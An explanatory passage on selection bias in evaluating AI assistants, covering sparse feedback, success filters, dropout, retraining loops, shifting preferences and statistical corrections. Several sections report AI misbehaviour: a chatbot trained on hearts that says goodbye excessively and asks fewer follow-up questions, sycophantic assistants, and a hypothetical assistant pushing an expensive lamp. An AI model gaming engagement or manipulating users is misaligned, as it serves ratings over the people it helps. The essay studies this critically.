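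Users of other products also rarely give feedback. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

Sparse feedback would matter less if it came from a random sample of people and conversations, but the hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identified four barriers to giving feedback, including difficulty checking an answer and explaining what is wrong with it. Both barriers are likely to be higher for confused users.

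People who rarely give feedback may also want different answers. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared answers written with and without a short profile of the user. A reward model trained on users' choices estimated which answer each person would prefer. It favored the personalized answer for 62.8% of users who often gave feedback and 61.3% of those who were mostly critical, but for only 39.5% of silent users and 38.1% of those who gave a little feedback. The last two groups made up 65.6% of the benchmark. The estimate for all users was 45.2%, but a developer who listened only to the vocal users would conclude that personalization helps.

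These are a model's predictions, and nobody asked the silent users. The benchmark also started from sessions with explicit negative feedback, so people who never complain are probably missing even from the silent group. AI critics also rejected 32.7% of sessions because the user's dislike might have resulted from an ambiguous or unanswerable request. This makes the remaining sessions fairer tests of the assistant, but it discards confused users who did give negative feedback.

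### A sample drawn from completed sales

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how selecting successes can mislead a company about its own assistant. On a Chinese matchmaking platform, human agents and an AI agent use chats to sell subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. The study examined whether chats with higher quality scores led to more sales.

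The pilot study used chats with human agents that ended in a sale and AI chats with high engagement. The second study used only chats with human agents, randomly sampled from those that ended in a sale and those that didn't.

| | Pilot | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 5 human, 10 AI | 60 human |
| Counted as sales | 60% of human chats, 0% of AI chats | 25 of 60, by design |
| Average quality score of sold chats (out of 5) | 2.48 | 2.82 |
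| Average quality score of unsold chats | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The researchers had no payment records during the pilot, so they judged outcomes from the conversations and counted only three of the five human chats as sales. They left one of the other two out of the score comparison because the customer's trust had collapsed after the purchase.

Comparing 60% with 0% gives almost no evidence about who sells better. Only 319 (0.5%) of the 59,316 human chats in the second study's pool led to a sale. An AI agent that sold as often as the humans in that pool would make no sales in ten random chats about 95% of the time.

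The pilot also suggested that better conversations were linked to fewer sales, but the second study found the opposite. Sampling was only part of the reason, because the second study also dropped the AI chats and used payment records. In the pilot, the AI agent scored well for remembering what customers had said but made no sales, so good memory appeared to be linked to failure. Among human agents, sales correlated with finding out what the customer needed (0.37) and choosing the right pace (0.35), but had no detectable correlation with memory (0.02).

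Even the second sample is incomplete, because Chen and colleagues required at least five customer messages in chats that led to a sale and eight in those that didn't. This leaves out parents who gave up almost at once.

### Dropout filters the data before anyone else does

People who stop using an assistant produce no more data, so dropout filters the data even if the company keeps every record. Most people who registered for *Talk2AI*, for example, had left before data cleaning began.

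The earlier example of assistants X and Y shows how strong this effect can be. X succeeds with 90% of clear customers and 30% of confused ones, and Y with 80% and 60%. Suppose that 70 clear and 30 confused new customers arrive every month, that everyone uses the assistant once a month, and that people return the next month only if it succeeded. The number of clear customers using X then settles at $70/(1-0.9)=700$. The other figures follow in the same way:

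| | Clear customers per month | Confused customers per month | Share confused | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 700 | 43 | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| Assistant Y | 350 | 75 | 17.6% | 76.5% |

Confused people make up 30% of new customers but only 5.8% of the customers in X's logs. A success filter would reduce their share to 2%. X has far more customers and a higher success rate, although Y does slightly better with new customers. A shop that cares only about returning customers might reasonably prefer X, but it could not tell from X's success rate that most confused customers leave after one visit.

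*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) similarly points out that a model's average accuracy can rise as some of the people it serves badly leave, even while its accuracy falls for the rest of them.

### Training the next model on those who stay

So far, the assistant in the example has not changed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on its current users. Let $N_k(t)$ be the number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k$ the average error they experience, $\nu$ the fraction who stay at a given level of error, and $b_k$ the number of new arrivals. Then

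$$N_k(t+1)=N_k(t)\,\nu\bigl(R_k(\theta_t)\bigr)+b_k ,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model that minimizes the average error over everyone present in round $t$.

In one of their examples, two groups want opposite things. Say one wants short answers, at $-1$ on a scale of length, and the other wants detailed answers, at $+1$. The model has to choose one length for everybody. The error is the squared distance between that length and the one a person wants, and a fraction $e^{-\text{error}}$ of people stay. If the groups are equal in size, the best choice is 0, and 37% of each group stay.

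This balance is unstable. If slightly more people want detail, the next model gives slightly longer answers, so more of the people who want detail stay and more of the others leave. When equal numbers of new people from each group arrive, the surplus of people who want detail at first grows by about 10% per round. Eventually, the model's answers suit one group almost perfectly, and nearly everyone in the other group leaves after one round.

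Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, prove a more general result for two groups. Suppose whenever a group's share of users grows, the retrained model retains more of that group and less of the other. Then, if the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and both are growing, a share that begins to fall will keep falling. They show that this condition can hold when the developer minimizes average error and people leave because of that same error. Requiring the model to treat the groups equally in some other respect may not help, because the groups can still leave at different rates.

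Both results depend on a conflict between the groups. There is a conflict if a model must give everyone answers of the same length, but a capable assistant can give short answers to some people and detailed answers to others. It could also ask confused customers more questions without bothering customers who are clear. That should weaken the loop, though the assistant still needs enough data from confused customers to learn what works for them.

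Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their model with people, asking 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. The workers then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of user departures and retraining, because running the rounds with people would have cost too much.

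In the simulation, ordinary training retained about 70% of the people typing African-American English. A method that gives more weight to examples with large errors retained about 85%, with only a slight loss for the other group. An agreement filter does nearly the reverse, discarding the cases that fit worst. However, the weighting method can give too much weight to noise or to users who deliberately supply bad data.

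### What has happened with AI assistants

Researchers do not appear to have measured the full loop with an AI assistant, in which badly served people leave and retraining on data from those who remain then changes the assistant. The closest case is Meta AI, whose developers trained on the small minority of messages that received hearts and then measured how users responded.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

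The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train two new versions of the chatbot. In a live test, the version trained with more weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where hearts were already common. That version's helpfulness score from another reward model fell by 16%.

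The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received a heart, and their share rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained most strongly on hearts. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Repeated goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear, which is when a follow-up question was most needed. The milder version increased hearts by 9.7% without the repeated goodbyes, and the team judged it the better compromise.

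Training on continued use can raise retention. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models trained to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and accept a message without asking for another version. After 30 days, retention was 30.3% higher than without a reward model. However, this average gain could come from keeping more of the people whom the chatbot already suited, with little change for everyone else.

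### Goals that develop during a conversation

A request often takes several messages to form. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of each of 180 conversations twice, once with the earlier messages and once without. An AI judge compared the answers and counted only differences that could affect what the user did next, such as a different recommendation. After weighting to match the original collections, the answers differed in this way in 44.7% of conversations (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The model answered only once per condition in each conversation, so part of the difference may be its ordinary variation.

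This is a problem for datasets that keep only the last request and its answer. If a customer asks about returning a lamp, says she would like a larger one and then asks "how much more would that be?", the last message makes little sense on its own.

Over months, the relevant message can be much further back. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, spanning up to 120 days, in *RealCompanion*. In a random sample, only 3.4% of messages depended on something outside the current exchange, and the earlier message was typically about 2,000 messages back. Most tests that sample messages at random would therefore barely detect that an assistant had forgotten a user's change of mind.

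Assistants may also keep following an old preference after it has changed. Behnam and colleagues cite HorizonBench, a benchmark of invented histories in which people's preferences change. All 25 models it tested tended to choose the preference from before the change. Real histories would be better evidence, but long ones come from people who kept using the product. Two of the ten people in *RealCompanion* account for 73% of its messages.

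### Following people for weeks or months

Longer studies show why continued use is a poor measure of benefit. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, a moderate increase of 0.39 standard deviations, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. Their stated motivation to use AI also fell between the last two surveys. A company that saw only steady use could mistake growing dependence for growing satisfaction. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that using AI caused the change.

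Leaving can also be a good outcome. Some users of AI companions interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) said their use began as casual or practical and gradually became emotionally important. One had created a character to help with a new job in healthcare and later began talking to her about other things. Others had turned to a companion during a difficult period and expected to stop when it passed. A retention measure would count users who stayed as successes and those who left as losses, regardless of what they gained.

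People's judgments can change through repeated use alone. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. This happened in every group, whether or not the chatbot was personalized. If researchers had tested only a personalized chatbot, they could have credited the whole increase to personalization.

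In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people who had a sycophantic (overly agreeable) assistant for three weeks increasingly used it to answer subjective questions about their lives. The increase was statistically significant for them but not for people with a balanced or a challenging assistant. However, the three trends did not differ significantly when compared directly ($p=0.99$), so this study also does not show that the assistant's style caused the increase.

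Some evidence suggests that AI changes what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that such support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. In its earlier experiments, people stated their preference immediately after one short conversation, so the effect may have been brief. The researchers also ran a month-long study with OpenAI in which people used AI daily and were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters or not. That design is much better suited to detecting lasting changes.

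Other effects may never appear in ratings of the assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, from a three-week study with 12 sessions. Someone affected might rate the assistant highly because other people had become less rewarding to talk to.

### When the assistant changes the standard

Most training methods assume a fixed reward function, which gives each outcome one value. If a person's preferences change, the same outcome can have different values at different times. An assistant that influences the change also influences the standard by which the person will judge it.

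Suppose someone asks for help writing reports. The assistant could teach her to write them or write them for her. The table gives invented values for how much she would favor each option, depending on whether and how her preferences have changed.

| Her preferences | Assistant teaches her | Assistant writes the reports |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 4 |
| After a month of being taught | 7 | 3 |
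| After a month of having reports written | 5 | 9 |

Suppose a user's final rating is 7 if the assistant teaches her and 9 if it writes the reports. A developer who compares these ratings will train the assistant to write the reports, although the user would have preferred teaching at the start and would still prefer it after being taught.

Let $v(x,p)$ be the value of outcome $x$ to someone with preferences $p$. Write $T$ for teaching and $W$ for writing, $p_0$ for her preferences at the start, and $p_T$ and $p_W$ for her preferences after each option. The difference between the final ratings has two parts:

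$$v(W,p_W)-v(T,p_T)=\underbrace{v(W,p_0)-v(T,p_0)}_{4-8\,=\,-4}+\underbrace{\bigl[v(W,p_W)-v(W,p_0)\bigr]-\bigl[v(T,p_T)-v(T,p_0)\bigr]}_{5-(-1)\,=\,6}.$$

By her original standard, having the reports written is 4 points worse. The change in her preferences adds 6 points, so it ends up 2 points ahead. Training on final ratings gives points from the change in her preferences the same weight as points by her original standard.

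Using her original preferences instead would remove the reward for changing them, but it would also ignore anything she learned. For example, after a month she might correctly conclude that writing reports was never worth her time. A stricter rule would favor an option only if it were better by all three standards. Neither option passes that test, so the developer would still have to decide which of her preferences should count.

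### What a final success label leaves out

Suppose the customer with the lamp stays to the end this time, exchanges it for the larger model and gives a thumbs-up. The shop's records show a completed exchange, so a success filter keeps the conversation. She may have wanted the larger lamp all along but struggled to say so. She may have learned from the assistant that her old lamp was too dim for the room. Or the assistant may have pushed the more expensive lamp until she agreed. The final database state and the rating could be the same in all three cases.

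The full conversation would help separate these cases, especially if it showed who first suggested the larger lamp and what reasons the assistant gave. But it might not show whether those reasons were true, or whether she would have made the same choice with better information.

Measuring whether she learned anything requires a different check, such as whether she can choose the right lamp for another room without help. The shop could ask her again a month later to find out whether she was steered into a purchase she regrets. It would also need to try to reach customers who ignored the first request, because people who feel misled may be the least willing to fill in another survey.

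## Statistical corrections for discarded interactions

The simplest way to correct for a filter is to keep the conversations it would discard and score them too. Statistical corrections are for when a company has already deleted those conversations or users never rated them. All such corrections need information from outside the retained data, as Wald needed the surface area of each part of the aircraft.

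### Weighting by the chance of survival

*Inverse probability weighting* counts each retained record as $1/p$ records, where $p$ is the probability that a record of its kind survived the filter. In the example of assistant X, the success filter keeps 630 of the 700 clear customers and 90 of the 300 confused ones. Dividing by the success rates restores the original numbers:

$$\frac{630}{0.9}=700,\qquad \frac{90}{0.3}=300 .$$

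A test with these proportions gives both assistants their true success rates, so Y ranks first again.

The shop can only do this if it recorded each customer's type and knows the success rate for each type. The 720 successful conversations do not contain those rates, so someone must have counted the failures for each type before deleting them. Weighting also cannot restore a group with which X never succeeds, because there are no records from that group to weight.

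Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues make similar assumptions in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which ranks language models by people's choices between their answers. Every pair of models must have some chance of being compared, and for a given prompt, whether a choice is missing must not depend on what the choice would have been. A leaderboard can guarantee the first condition because it decides which pairs to show, but it can't guarantee the second if visitors decide whether to vote.

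Small probabilities of success make the correction unreliable even when they are above zero. If X succeeded with 3% of confused customers, nine successful conversations would represent 300, so one unusual customer would count about 33 times.

Weighting also treats the confused customers in the data as typical of all confused customers. Suppose 100 of the 300 are mildly confused and X succeeds with 75% of them, while 200 are badly confused and X succeeds with 7.5%. That still makes 90 successes, but 75 of them come from mildly confused customers. Suppose Y succeeds with 80% and 50% of these two groups. If the test copies the retained mix, including the share of mildly confused customers, the scores are:

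| | True success rate | Filtered, no weights | Filtered, weighted by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 72% | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Assistant Y | 74% | 79.4% | 78.5% |

Weighting removes less than a third of X's error, and X still ranks first.

### How corrections perform in tests

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) reports a similar shortfall with a real success filter. To check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, researchers can change a value partway through a problem and see whether the final answer changes correctly. Some published analyses include only problems the model originally got right. GLM-5.3 passed this check on 50.7% of 1,000 arithmetic problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally got right. Weighting by the number of operations in each problem removed only 23–34%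 of the gap.

The gap was positive for all four models that made some mistakes, although two of the confidence intervals included zero. Counting unreadable answers as failures made the gaps larger. Pan and Pan did not need a correction, because a program could compute the right answer to every altered problem. They recommend scoring all problems whenever possible.

No program can determine what a user thought if they left no feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated this problem with answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. It counted an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating if they were dissatisfied. By that standard, 62.5% of the answers were satisfactory, but the ratings alone gave an estimate of 26.2%, and weighting them by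 topic gave 37.9%. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, the weighted estimate was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points.

Morandi and Viswanathan's best model estimated 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. It started from rough assumptions that satisfied users leave a rating about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. Morandi and Viswanathan write that a company can get such figures from its own feedback channel. But counts of thumbs up and thumbs down do not give these rates unless the company also knows how many users were satisfied, which is what it is trying to find out. The 7% also matches the average in the simulation, which gave the model an advantage in the test. When satisfaction had no effect on who left a rating, the model was off by 12.5 points.

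These assumptions can change the estimate a lot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, reports that 75.7% of the ratings in its October 2024 sample of rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude were thumbs up. This implies that about 89% of all users were satisfied if dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, but only about 61% if they were half as likely.

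The method itself also dropped 49% of the answers because their prompts did not fit any cluster of similar prompts, which probably excluded many unusual requests.

Some developers would like to learn from user actions such as copying an answer, which are more common than ratings but harder to interpret. A user who copies an answer probably likes it, but users may also like answers they don't copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated copying on three datasets and trained reward models on the results. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

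| Dataset | No correction | Inverse probability weighting | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.787 |

Weighting barely improved results on UltraFeedback and worsened them on HelpSteer. The researchers attribute this weakness to the way such methods treat every uncopied answer as disliked. Their own method estimates the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer. Their proof that this removes the bias requires those estimates to be correct, and the simulation assumes that people copy only answers they like.

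Another approach combines weights with predictions. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, consider ratings that are missing because the rater failed an attention check or abandoned the task. A model predicts everyone's rating, and the ratings that do exist show how far off the predictions are:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{average prediction for everyone}+\text{weighted average of (rating}-\text{prediction) for those who rated}.$$

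Suppose the model predicts that 80% of customers are satisfied in both groups, when the true figures are 80% for clear customers and 50% for confused ones. Among customers who left a rating, the predictions are then right for clear customers and 30 points too high for confused ones. With weights that restore confused customers to 30% of the total, the average error is 9 points. Subtracting this from the average prediction of 80% gives 71%, which is correct. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged about zero under any weights. The method is called *doubly robust* because it needs only the predictions or the weights to be right, not both.

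In simulations based on PRISM and DICES, two collections of human ratings, the method's confidence intervals stayed reliable under stronger selection than those of existing methods. But its weights and predictions both rely on what the researchers recorded about the raters and the content. If some people with similar records drop out because of the rating they would have given, the weights and predictions can both be wrong.

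### Worst-case bounds

A company can also calculate how much the missing conversations could change the result without making assumptions about them. Suppose a filter keeps 720 of 1,000 conversations, and 648 of those (90%) favor answer A over answer B. If all 280 discarded conversations favored B, A's true share would be 64.8%. If they all favored A, it would be $(648+280)/1000=92.8\%$. The true share lies between these bounds, so most of the 1,000 conversations favor A whatever the filter removed.

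The distance between the bounds is the share of missing data, here 28 points. For ratings from 1 to $M$, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, give the corresponding bounds on the average:

$$r\bar y+(1-r)\quad\text{and}\quad r\bar y+M(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the share of people who left a rating and $\bar y$ is their average. If 72% of customers give an average of 4.5 stars out of 5, the average for all customers is between 3.52 and 4.64. No method can narrow this range without more information or further assumptions.

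The bounds are often too wide to be useful. Developers in *Reading Between the Lines* rated 0.6% of turns, so the bounds on their satisfaction would be 99.4 points apart. Bounds are also weak evidence about rankings. If one assistant leads another by 5 points on the 72% of cases that remain, its true lead could be anywhere from −24.4 to 31.6 points. The bounds would show that the first assistant is better only if it led by more than 39 points on those cases.

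Transcripts can narrow the range if the company still has them. Suppose a language model labels each conversation "resolved" or "unresolved". Among customers who left a rating, it labels 90% of the satisfied and 20% of the dissatisfied as resolved. Among customers who left no rating, it labels 62% as resolved. If it makes the same kinds of error in both groups, the satisfied share $q$ of the silent customers follows from

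$$0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.62,\qquad q=0.6 .$$

The labels can be inaccurate, as long as they are equally inaccurate for customers who gave a rating and those who would have given the same rating but didn't. With five possible ratings and only two labels, the equations no longer have a single solution, but they still narrow the bounds. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, Chen and colleagues narrowed the bounds by about 89%.

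The assumption fails if the labels reflect something else that affects who leaves a rating, such as how talkative a customer is. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend asking the language model about the conversation's outcome and keeping customers' personal histories out of the prompt. Their method can also show how much wider the bounds become if the assumption is only roughly true.

### Heckman's selection model

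The economist James Heckman's model, published in 1979, uses two equations, one for whether an outcome appears in the data and one for the outcome itself. Applied to ratings, a customer leaves one if $z\gamma+u>0$, and the rating is $y=x\beta+\varepsilon$. Here $z$ and $x$ are recorded characteristics, and $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are unrecorded influences. If $u$ and $\varepsilon$ have a correlation of $\rho$ and follow a joint normal distribution, the average among those who leave a rating is

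$$x\beta+\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z\gamma)}{\Phi(z\gamma)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The second term is the selection bias. It is largest for people who were unlikely to leave a rating but did so anyway. Once a researcher has estimated this term, subtracting it gives the average for everyone.

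To estimate the bias reliably, the model needs a variable that affects whether people leave a rating but not what they think. Suppose the shop sends a reminder to a random half of its customers. Without a reminder, 10% leave a rating and 40% of those are satisfied. With one, 30% leave a rating and 60% of those are satisfied. If the reminder only adds people, the additional 20% of customers must be 70% satisfied, since

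$$\frac{0.30\times 60-0.10\times 40}{0.20}=70 .$$

So customers who are more reluctant to leave a rating are happier, and the 70% who still leave none may be even happier. The model extends the trend to them using the assumed normal distribution. Without a variable like the reminder, the whole correction depends on that assumption. A voucher would be a poor substitute for the reminder because it might make people rate more generously.

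Correcting for a success filter requires a variable that affects whether the assistant succeeds but not what the customer wants. A random fault in the order system might qualify, although it could annoy customers and change their answers.

It would be easier to exempt a random sample from the filter. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues for deliberate interventions when collecting preference data, because passively collected data have limits that are hard to overcome later. If a filter would discard 28,000 of 100,000 conversations, a company could keep a random 5% of those 28,000, or 1,400, and give each a weight of 20. For the discarded conversations, a percentage estimated from a yes-or-no question would then have a standard error of at most 1.3 points, and conversations from every group would have some chance of being kept.

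### Counting everyone who entered

The standard way to handle dropout in clinical trials is to count everyone enrolled, including people who stopped treatment. Suppose 100 people take a drug and 100 take a placebo. Side effects cause half of the drug group to stop, and 40 of the 50 who finish recover, along with 5 of those who stopped. Everyone finishes the placebo, and 60 recover. The drug looks better than the placebo among people who finished, at 80% to 60%, but it is worse among everyone enrolled, at 45% to 60%.

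Trials therefore usually compare everyone in the groups they were originally assigned to, which statisticians call *intention-to-treat* analysis. The researchers still have to find out what happened to those who stopped. If they can't, they need bounds or one of the other corrections.

Trial reports also include a flow diagram that gives the number of people who enrolled, dropped out for each reason and entered the analysis. A benchmark could provide the same information in a table. Here is one for the shop's data, with invented reasons for removal:

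| Stage | Clear customers | Confused customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Removed: left before the end | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Removed: finished, but task failed | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Kept for scoring | 630 | 90 | 720 |
| X's score, all customers / filtered mix | | | 72% / 82.5% |
| Y's score, all customers / filtered mix | | | 74% / 77.5% |

The last two rows show that the filter changes the ranking, and the rows above show why. The shop would have to decide which conversations count as entered before knowing how they went, for example by taking every conversation from a given week.

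Some researchers already report part of this. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) includes a diagram of its exclusions, which shows that 254 of 420 people passed the checks in one experiment and 293 of 420 in another, and that 29 of 54 language models passed. For ChatBench, Chang and colleagues released their pilot conversations as well as those they analyzed.

Studies in at least one related field rarely report enough to show how much data is missing. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies that used language technology to analyze students' evaluations of teaching. Only 25 gave enough information to work out the response rate. Of the 90 studies that explained how they handled missing data, 68 deleted incomplete records.

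### When to filter anyway

One problem with keeping discarded conversations is privacy, since people who gave up on an assistant may not want a company to store what they wrote. The study of Claude used rated conversations partly because Anthropic keeps them longer than others, so the study's analysis over time covers only people who chose to leave a rating. A company can delete the text and keep counts of outcomes by type of customer, which are enough for weighting and for a flow table. But without the text, it can't relabel the conversations or correct a poor definition of "confused".

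Labeling discarded conversations also costs money, and AI labels reduce that cost only up to a point. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that use $n$ human labels to remove the bias from a much larger set of AI labels when training a model. Unless the two kinds of label are perfectly correlated in their effect on training, these methods' random error has a floor proportional to $1/n$, however many AI labels the developer adds. The paper's own method can go below this floor only by accepting some of the AI labels' bias.

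Weighting would be a mistake for spam, because spam does not come from the people a benchmark is meant to represent, and weighting would count the surviving spam several times over. The safest rules for removing spam use signs such as duplicate messages or impossible typing speeds, and do not depend on whether the assistant succeeded. Attention checks are riskier because a confused participant can fail them, so it is worth reporting results with and without the people who failed.

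Reweighting cannot make some labels usable, such as the three different scores that one person gave the same greeting. Dropping such ratings is reasonable if asking the same question again shows that they are noise, but soft labels are better if people consistently disagree. A test item with the wrong answer recorded should also be removed, provided that the check for errors does not depend on which assistants got the item right.

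A success filter is often the right choice for training an assistant, although step-level filtering can keep the good parts of failed conversations. The developer can still weight the successful conversations by type of customer, so that the 90 confused customers count as 300, but the weights should not depend on what the assistant did. Dividing by the success rate of each action would restore each action to the frequency with which the original assistant took it, which would undo the improvement that Russo proved.
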